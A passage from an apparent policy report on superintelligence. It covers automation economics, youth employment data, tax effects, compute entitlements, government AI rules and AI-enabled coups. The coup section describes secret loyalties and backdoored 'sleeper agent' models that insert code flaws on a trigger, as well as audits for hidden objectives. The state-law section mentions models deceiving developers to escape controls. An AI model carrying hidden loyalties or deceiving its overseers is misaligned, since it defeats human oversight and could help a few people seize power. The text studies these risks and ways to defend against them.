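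A company also bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose continuing a training run has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage to the company and $100 billion to everyone else. The expected loss is $50 million for the company and just over $1 billion in total. If a pause costs $300 million, the company is better off continuing, although society would gain from the pause. Making companies liable for all damage would correct this incentive for moderate accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

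Nobody has yet tested voluntary restraint with a long pause. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a two-week pause sets a company back about a ninth of a doubling, which it can probably make up. A six-month pause would set it back one and a half doublings, and it might lose the lead. Even a company convinced that the pause was necessary would hesitate unless its competitors stopped too, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so. A government could order all the developers in its territory to stop at the same time, but it would still need a verifiable agreement to stop those abroad.

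## Growth, jobs and public revenue

The economic cost of pausing AI development depends on how much AI would otherwise add to the economy. Economists' estimates range from a modest boost to an economy that doubles every four years. Economists can model what would follow if machines could do a given share of all work, but their models can't predict how large that share will be. Payroll records and surveys show what has happened since 2022, when AI could do only part of most jobs.

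### Why unautomated tasks limit growth

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks, and automation as machines taking over some of those tasks from people. In the simplest version, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, long-run growth in output per worker is

g / (1 − α)

where g depends on the growth of general technology and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If g is 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 5% when they do 80%, and 20% when they do 95%. But people have been automating work for 200 years, and US growth stayed roughly steady for most of the twentieth century.

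Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this by treating production as a series of tasks that are all necessary. A builder with unlimited bricks, for example, still needs an electrician. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI does 80 of those hours instantly and for free while the other 20 stay the same. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, they can make five times as many products, but further improvements in AI at the first 80 hours of work can't raise output beyond that.

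The limit is exactly fivefold only if producers can't use more of one task to make up for less of another. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when they can't do it at all. If s is the share of work left to people and machines are free and unlimited, output in this kind of model can rise at most by a factor of

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

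| Share of work automated | Maximum rise if σ = 0 | Maximum rise if σ = 0.25 | Maximum rise if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 8.5-fold | 25-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 54-fold | 400-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 464-fold | 10,000-fold |

At σ = 1 or more there is no limit. Even a fivefold rise would be very large, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 80 years to achieve it. Reaching it in ten years would require growth of more than 17% a year. The bottleneck therefore limits how far output can rise before machines take over more tasks, but growth could be fast until output reaches that limit.

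The same mechanism can protect wages. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on those goods and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one scenario that Aghion and colleagues study, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do a tiny share of tasks, yet labour still earns about two thirds of income because those tasks are essential and expensive.

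Cost disease also makes total growth a poor measure of how much AI changes people's lives. Coey (2025) points out that overall growth can be slow even while broad sectors change radically and living standards rise greatly. For example, medicines could become far better and cheaper while spending on care homes makes up a growing share of the economy.

### When growth would explode and wages would collapse

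If machines could do every task, including building more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit output. Suppose that each year a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output, their owners reinvest half of that in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out. The economy would then grow by 20% a year. Strictly speaking, growth is explosive only if the growth rate itself keeps rising, which also requires the machines to keep improving.

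Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which AI eventually does everything people can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four of their scenarios. In one, growth settles at 18% a year, so output doubles about every four years, while labour's share of income drops sharply.

A superintelligence might have no robots to lay bricks or care for patients, in which case physical work would limit growth. Land and some minerals are also limited, and Korinek and Suh find that such shortages could slow growth and make a fall in wages worse. A superintelligence might design better robots and find substitutes for scarce materials, but somebody would still have to get permission for the factories and build them. The economic models don't show how long that would take.

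Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. A simple example shows how wages can fall long before machines can do everything. Suppose 100 workers make 100 products, spending half their time on each of two tasks that can't substitute for each other. If machines take over the first task, all the workers move to the second and could do it for 200 products.

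If there are enough machines for 300 products, workers are the scarce input. Output doubles, and competition for workers pushes up their pay. If there are only enough machines for 150 products, output still rises by half, but there are too few machines to employ every worker. Workers compete for jobs and wages collapse, while the owners of the machines collect almost all the income. Real economies are less extreme because producers can usually adjust their methods, but the example shows that wages can fall even as output rises.

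In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may rise forever if there is an endless supply of ever more complex tasks that machines haven't yet mastered. But if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because no employer would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo similarly concluded that labour's share of income would fall towards zero in an economy with AGI. People would still have some work, but growth wouldn't depend on it.

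Aghion and colleagues get a much better result for workers because they assume that machines are plentiful but never quite take over every task. Neither assumption is safe if superintelligence arrives. But people may still pay for human judges, priests or athletes even when a machine would do the job better, and nobody knows how many jobs that preference could support.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

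The clearest sign so far of a change in employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or take over.

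Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

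The best evidence that AI is partly responsible for the declines is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they use it to help them do tasks themselves. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

There are several rival explanations:

- **Timing.** In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Few firms used AI even a year later.
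- **Remote work.** Deming suspects it is the real cause, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. The gap in the ADP data remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.
- **Interest rates.** Higher rates may have hit some exposed industries harder. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it survives a control for exposure to them.
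- **Education.** The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education an occupation requires. This could mean that something else has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI affects these jobs because it is good at what people learn from textbooks.

A critique published by the US think tank EIG (2026) argues that the case for blaming AI for falling employment among young workers is flawed. The evidence from government data is mixed. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, from the US Census Bureau, uses administrative records that link workers to employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring fell immediately after the release, which is hard to attribute to AI unless employers were hiring less in anticipation of its effects.

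Other data make AI's effect on jobs less clear. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the government's household survey and finds that the number of young workers without a degree fell in exposed occupations, while the number of graduates rose. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, which suggests a cause broader than AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and total employment.

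In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. A reasonable reading is that something else started the fall in junior hiring and that AI has probably added to it since.

### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

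If AI is keeping young people from entering work, new graduates should be among the first affected. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026. It compares this with earlier summers, because graduate unemployment rises every June, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees.

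Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in any of these comparisons. The rate was 7.3%, higher than in the summer of 2025 but within its normal range, according to a Greek news report on the study. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

A household survey can miss a moderate change in such a small group. If it reached 1,500 of these graduates each summer, for example, the rate would have to change by nearly two percentage points to stand out from chance. The result also doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures showing that 42%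 of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which usually means having a job that doesn't require a degree.

### More code, but not much more software

Software developers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their output is an early test of whether unautomated tasks hold back production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

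Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose 50%, and releases of finished software rose only 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

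The pattern fits the weak-link model, because people still have to review code, decide what to release and find users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. If that held for the whole economy, automating 80% of work would raise output by a factor of about 8.5 at most. But the estimate covers only one industry, and better AI could also take over the reviewing.

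The study could also overstate the effect of AI tools if developers tend to adopt them just as they begin a busy project, although the same method found no similar effect for tools without AI. It misses most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

Use of AI across the economy is still patchy. Surveys suggest that nearly half of US workers have used generative AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but far fewer firms report using it. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. By the summer of 2026 the share had reached about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, though the survey's question may have changed in between. These figures count a firm as a user whether it has reorganised its production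 around AI or has one employee who drafts emails with it.

### What small effects can tell us

Suppose the 22% of firms that use AI have each automated a tenth of their work completely. In the simplest version of the weak-link model, their output rises by 11%, and the whole economy's by about 2.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which could easily go unnoticed amid normal changes in growth.

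Early effects on output would be small even in an economy on its way to full automation. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, automating the first half of all work only doubles output, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Wages are also a poor warning, since in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Neither steady employment in 2026 nor trouble for young programmers therefore settles whether forecasts of superintelligence are right. The data do show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. Stronger evidence of a larger change would be job losses among experienced workers, the number of software releases growing as fast as the amount of code written, or a sustained fall in labour's share of national income, which would also threaten government budgets.

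### Tax revenue when income moves to capital

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits and other income from capital. Suppose labour receives 60% of national income and pays 30% in tax, while capital receives the other 40% and pays 15%. Revenue is 18% plus 6%, or 24% of income. If labour's share falls to 40% and tax rates stay the same, revenue is 12% plus 9%, or 21% of income, which is an eighth less.

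| Labour's share of income | Revenue as a share of income | Growth in income needed to keep revenue the same | Tax on capital needed to keep revenue at 24% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | None | 15% |
| 40% | 21% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% | 22.5% |
| 0% | 15% | 60% | 24% |

Fast growth would soon make up the loss. With growth of 18% a year, the 14% increase would take about ten months, compared with nearly seven years at 2%. The worst case for a treasury is therefore an AI that replaces workers but adds little to output.

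Public spending would probably rise as well. Paying a tenth of the workforce half its former wages would cost about 3% of national income, as much as the revenue lost in the example. Governments also pay for a lot of teaching and nursing, and cost disease would make this work more expensive as long as people have to do it.

Countries without large AI companies would have a harder time maintaining public revenue. If the 20 points of income that workers lost went to foreign companies whose profits the government couldn't tax, revenue would fall to 18% of the original income. A higher tax on domestic capital wouldn't apply to those profits.

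### Policies for different kinds of loss

A government that prepares to help workers who need six months to find a similar job may do little for those whose skills have permanently lost their value, and vice versa.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | When to start it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Loss of income between jobs | As soon as unemployment rises quickly | It runs out, and it excludes most people who have never had a job |
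| Wage insurance | Lower pay in the next job | When displaced workers find work but earn less | It doesn't help if there are no jobs |
| Tax on AI services | Lost revenue, including on sales by foreign companies | When spending on AI is a large share of the economy | It discourages useful automation |
| Higher taxes on capital | Lost revenue as income moves to owners | When labour's share of income falls for several years | Owners can move investment and profits abroad |
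| Public ownership stakes | People without shares miss the gains | Before AI companies' profits surge | The government profits from companies it regulates |
| Tradable compute entitlement | People lose the leverage that their work gives them | Before most work loses its value | Nobody has tried it |

The one effect of AI on jobs that already shows up in the data is weaker hiring of new graduates, and unemployment insurance is poorly suited to it. In most US states, it requires a record of earnings, so a graduate whom nobody hires gets nothing, and it lasts at most 26 weeks. Paying employers to take on trainees would address the problem better. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that existing safety nets could cope with job losses in many industries at once, or that retraining could keep up with AI.

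The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale, for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker who went from $45,000 to $35,000 received $5,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. That result depended on other jobs being available. If AI pushed down wages everywhere, the cost would rise sharply just as tax revenue fell.

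Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a targeted value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, but leave the details for later. One important detail is whether businesses, which buy much of the AI, could reclaim the tax, as they normally can with value-added tax. If they could, it would raise little, but if they couldn't, it would penalise automation and encourage companies to run open-weight models on their own machines. Even a 20% tax would recover the three points of revenue lost in the example only if spending on AI services reached 15% of national income.

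Ownership stakes work more like insurance, because they would be worth most if wages fell. A public fund that received 5% of all capital income would collect 3% of national income if capital's share rose to 60%, just enough to replace the lost revenue. A government that waited to buy until profits surged would pay a price that already reflected them. But a treasury that depended on dividends from AI companies would have a reason to object when a safety regulator wanted to halt a training run.

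### Sharing income and sharing power

Taxes, rebates and dividends can distribute income, but the recipients depend on whoever sends the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Workers have more leverage than dividend recipients because they can stop working, and a government funded by taxes on their wages needs them to continue.

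To preserve some of that leverage, Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that person could activate or lease. Citizens could live partly on the rent and could refuse to let a company or government use their share.

An equal share of the country's compute would currently earn each American a modest income. Estimates imply that the United States has 16 times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of a chip per American. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that share would earn around $3,800 a year before electricity and other costs. This assumes the government distributed all the compute in the country, including what companies have already paid for. Distributing a tenth of it would bring each person about $380. The entitlement would also have to be a share of whatever compute exists at the time,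 because particular chips become obsolete within years.

Shares of compute are less likely to give citizens bargaining power than income. One person who withholds a fifth of a chip has no effect, so citizens would have to act together, as strikers do. Many would probably lease their share to the highest bidder instead, and a few brokers could end up controlling most of the compute. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who built large holdings. Banning sales and limiting leases to a few months would reduce this danger, though people who needed the money would still renew their leases.

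A key also gives citizens control only if the lock holds, and whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the chips and might bypass it. A government could also pass a law forbidding citizens to withhold compute from hospitals or the army, much as many governments restrict strikes in essential services. The scheme would complicate nonproliferation as well, since about 3,500 people could pool their shares to match the 750 H100s at which the November export rule begins to apply to Chinese customers abroad.

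Citizens have the most power to demand such an entitlement while the economy still needs their work, but that is also when it seems least urgent. Once their work had lost its value, the owners of the compute would have little reason to agree to it.

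## What governments have adopted and how their power would be checked

Guaranteeing citizens a share of compute would require legislation, and legislatures have so far passed few laws on advanced AI. Governments have mostly adopted plans, pledges and voluntary tests. Official documents and laws don't show whether officials would enforce a rule against a company they depend on, and most of the rules are too new for anyone to know.

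### American plans and voluntary tests

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead other countries. Its introduction, in the copy on Chiang's website, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a national security imperative. Several of the recommended measures would suit a strategy for superintelligence, including government tests of leading models for security risks, location checks on exported chips, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and research on AI's effects on jobs. But the plan is only a statement to agencies of what the president wants, and it places no duty on developers.

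In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make American developers report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

In 2026 the Trump administration moved back towards testing AI models, but did not make it compulsory. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

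Companies can give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part. It makes sense to keep test questions about germ weapons secret, but the government could do that and still publish who took part and what the testers concluded. The order also covers only models headed for release, not those a company keeps for internal use.

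### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in its single page:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
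3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". The accord is not legally binding, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

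According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, while Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 gave them little to check.

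Auditing is the accord's weak point. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said they face possible conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

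Financial auditing had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditors have no federal inspector. New California laws create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring.

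### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. According to the same report, the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

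The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. By early December there was no public sign of the report, and the Force's most concrete public product was the dates for the accord. The Force also has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can recommend a rule but can't impose one, however senior its members are.

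Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has rejected a pause and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms. He compares the approach to early aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. That comparison supports stronger powers than he has asked for, because American regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

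Kupor seems to want more than self-reporting. MeriTalk reports that he told CNBC the government wouldn't "just sit around" waiting for companies to say they had done their work, and suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce. An industry body could do some of this. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, but it works because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can punish firms itself. An AI version would need an agency with similar powers behind it.

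The Justice Department has also formed its own task force, whose six functions include coordinating AI prosecutions and serving as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's programmes continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

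### State laws and the bills in Congress

The binding American rules on leading developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The last duty is unusual, and it is valuable because it covers the period in which automated AI research would begin.

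The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

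New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits. None of these laws lets a state official order a company to stop training a model. California's fixed computing threshold will also become less effective as software improves, and so would the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them, but that December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that only a statute can displace state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But pressure can work without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits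 from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would come closest to giving the federal government the power it lacks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill rightly covers internal use, but "imminent" may be too strict, since OpenAI's staff saw no imminent risk on 27 June.

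The original bill would have barred new state rules in the areas it covers. A revised outline from its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan also wants audits of recursive self-improvement and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

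Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A ban on superintelligence is even less likely to become law. The Sanders-Casar bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Today's agents already do both, so the bill might cover AI far less capable than superintelligence.

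### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act contains the most relevant binding rules outside the United States. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, limit its risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to have a model withdrawn from the European market.

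These duties extend beyond today's systems, because the act's code of practice lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The act's rules on particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, concern present-day products. The act has two gaps that matter for superintelligence. It exempts military and national security uses, and it may not cover a model that a company develops and uses only in its own laboratory.

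China's binding rules are strict but mostly concern what the public sees. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service. The rules don't cover internal research because they exempt developers who don't offer the technology to the public. Documents about longer-term risks have less legal force. A governance framework issued in September 2025 by a Chinese standards committee warns of losing control over advanced AI, and the government's global action plan, issued that July, calls for international cooperation on risk. In practice, the Communist Party could stop a Chinese laboratory without a specific law, but outsiders couldn't know when it would.

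The United Kingdom has the reverse combination, strong expertise and weak powers. AISI tests leading models before release and studies loss of control, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In 2024 the government promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block foreign takeovers of British AI companies, though this power would have mattered more before Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

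| Need | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Voluntary federally, binding in some states | Binding for public services, absent for internal research | Binding for large models | Voluntary |
| Deterrence or agreement | Voluntary: talks and an incident channel with China | Voluntary: the same talks | Voluntary: summit declarations | Voluntary: summit declarations |
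| Control of inputs | Binding: chip export controls | Binding: rare-earth export controls | Binding: national export licences, including Dutch ones for ASML's machines | Binding: export licences and takeover reviews |
| Testing | Voluntary federally, binding audits in Illinois | Binding for public services | Binding for large models | Voluntary |
| Power to halt | Absent for domestic models | Binding for public services | Binding for sales in Europe | Absent |
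| Economic adjustment to AI | Absent | Absent | Binding but small: a fund that helps redundant workers | Absent |

The table leaves out ordinary unemployment insurance and includes only published measures. No government has adopted MAIM as a declared policy, though intelligence agencies may have plans they haven't disclosed.

Governments have gone furthest in controlling AI inputs because export control laws already existed and the costs fall partly on foreigners, whereas a power to halt development imposes costs on domestic companies. The EU can have a model withdrawn from sale in Europe, but that wouldn't stop its developer from training a successor in California.

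### Who should build the most capable systems

Regulation assumes that companies will keep building the most capable systems. Private development has advantages. Investors pay for it, competition keeps any one group from owning all the best models, and officials can criticise a company more freely than their own government. But a company bears only part of the harm it might cause, and no AI company yet claims it can keep out the most determined foreign intelligence services.

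A state project could call on intelligence agencies to guard the model weights, and could pause without worrying about domestic competitors. But it would have to replace hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. The same government would also develop the systems, inspect them and buy them for its military, and secrecy would make outside checks harder. Harry Truman investigated wartime spending as a senator and then served as vice president, yet he got a full account of the Manhattan Project only after he became president.

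An American president could not take over the laboratories by decree. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorization from Congress. Courts could also cite the ruling to block a president who tried to halt a training run with emergency powers that Congress had granted for something else.

Public-private projects divide the work. DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors and the University of California ran Los Alamos. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium through Urenco, a commercial company that a committee of the three governments supervises. Urenco still operates, but the arrangement didn't stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

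The best choice probably depends on how dangerous the systems are. For models like today's, private development with compulsory audits and a power to halt it looks better than a state monopoly, because inspectors can still test the systems and one company's mistake is usually recoverable. In fully automated AI research, a mistake or theft might be impossible to undo. A legislature could leave ordinary products to companies but allow such research only at guarded sites, with government and independent inspectors present. It would have to define in advance when that restriction applies, and public data on how much of the research AI does are still too poor for that.

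### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's officers refused and the coup collapsed. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the protection that such refusals provide.

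Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 60%. Adding more AI workers wouldn't restore the protection those people provided, because copies of the same model would probably all obey or all refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen:

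- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** An executive or engineer trains a model to serve him covertly, and the model keeps that loyalty after the army or government adopts it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, perhaps because automated research has just produced it.

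Secret loyalty is the easiest of these to study with present models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Hidden objectives can be detected, however. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with the model didn't. An auditor looking for secret loyalties therefore needs far more access than the accord guarantees.

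The proposed safeguards address the three dangers. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts would inspect models and training records for hidden loyalties. Military and government AI would have to obey the law rather than an individual, and armies would buy AI from several suppliers. Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that the courts, the legislature and the opposition weren't left with worse AI than the executive.

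Some critics doubt that AI makes a coup much more likely. Coups need physical force, and armies have few robots that could hold a capital city. That makes an early takeover by a company unlikely, but it is less of an obstacle for a president, who already commands an army and mainly needs people to obey orders. Rivals could also use their own AI to resist, unless one group had far better AI than the rest.

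A harder objection is that people don't fully control an AI system that may disobey a commander because it judges an order unlawful. The system might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. A would-be dictator could also get around its refusals by changing the law first, as elected leaders have often done on the way to autocracy. The problem would be smaller if the system refused only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest legislators to prevent a vote, and sent doubtful ones to a court, but this wouldn't help if the court was already under the leader's control.

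The safeguards also conflict with other parts of a national strategy. Wider access to powerful models helps opposition parties but also spies and criminals. Merging the leading laboratories into one project makes the model weights easier to guard but also makes it easier to carry out a coup. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would be a mistake for this reason. A government that sets one up should at least have different people control its off switch, audit reports and training instructions.

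### Countries without a leading developer

Most governments can't build superintelligence or stop others from building it. Many have chosen the cheapest option, alliance with a leading country. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records the signatories' shared view that AI should rest on trusted cooperation over minerals, energy, computing and chips. That shared view doesn't oblige anyone to deliver chips or model access in a crisis. France built its own nuclear weapons partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, and an ally that depends on American AI would have similar doubts. Such an ally should at least ask for guaranteed amounts of computing and a part in safety tests.

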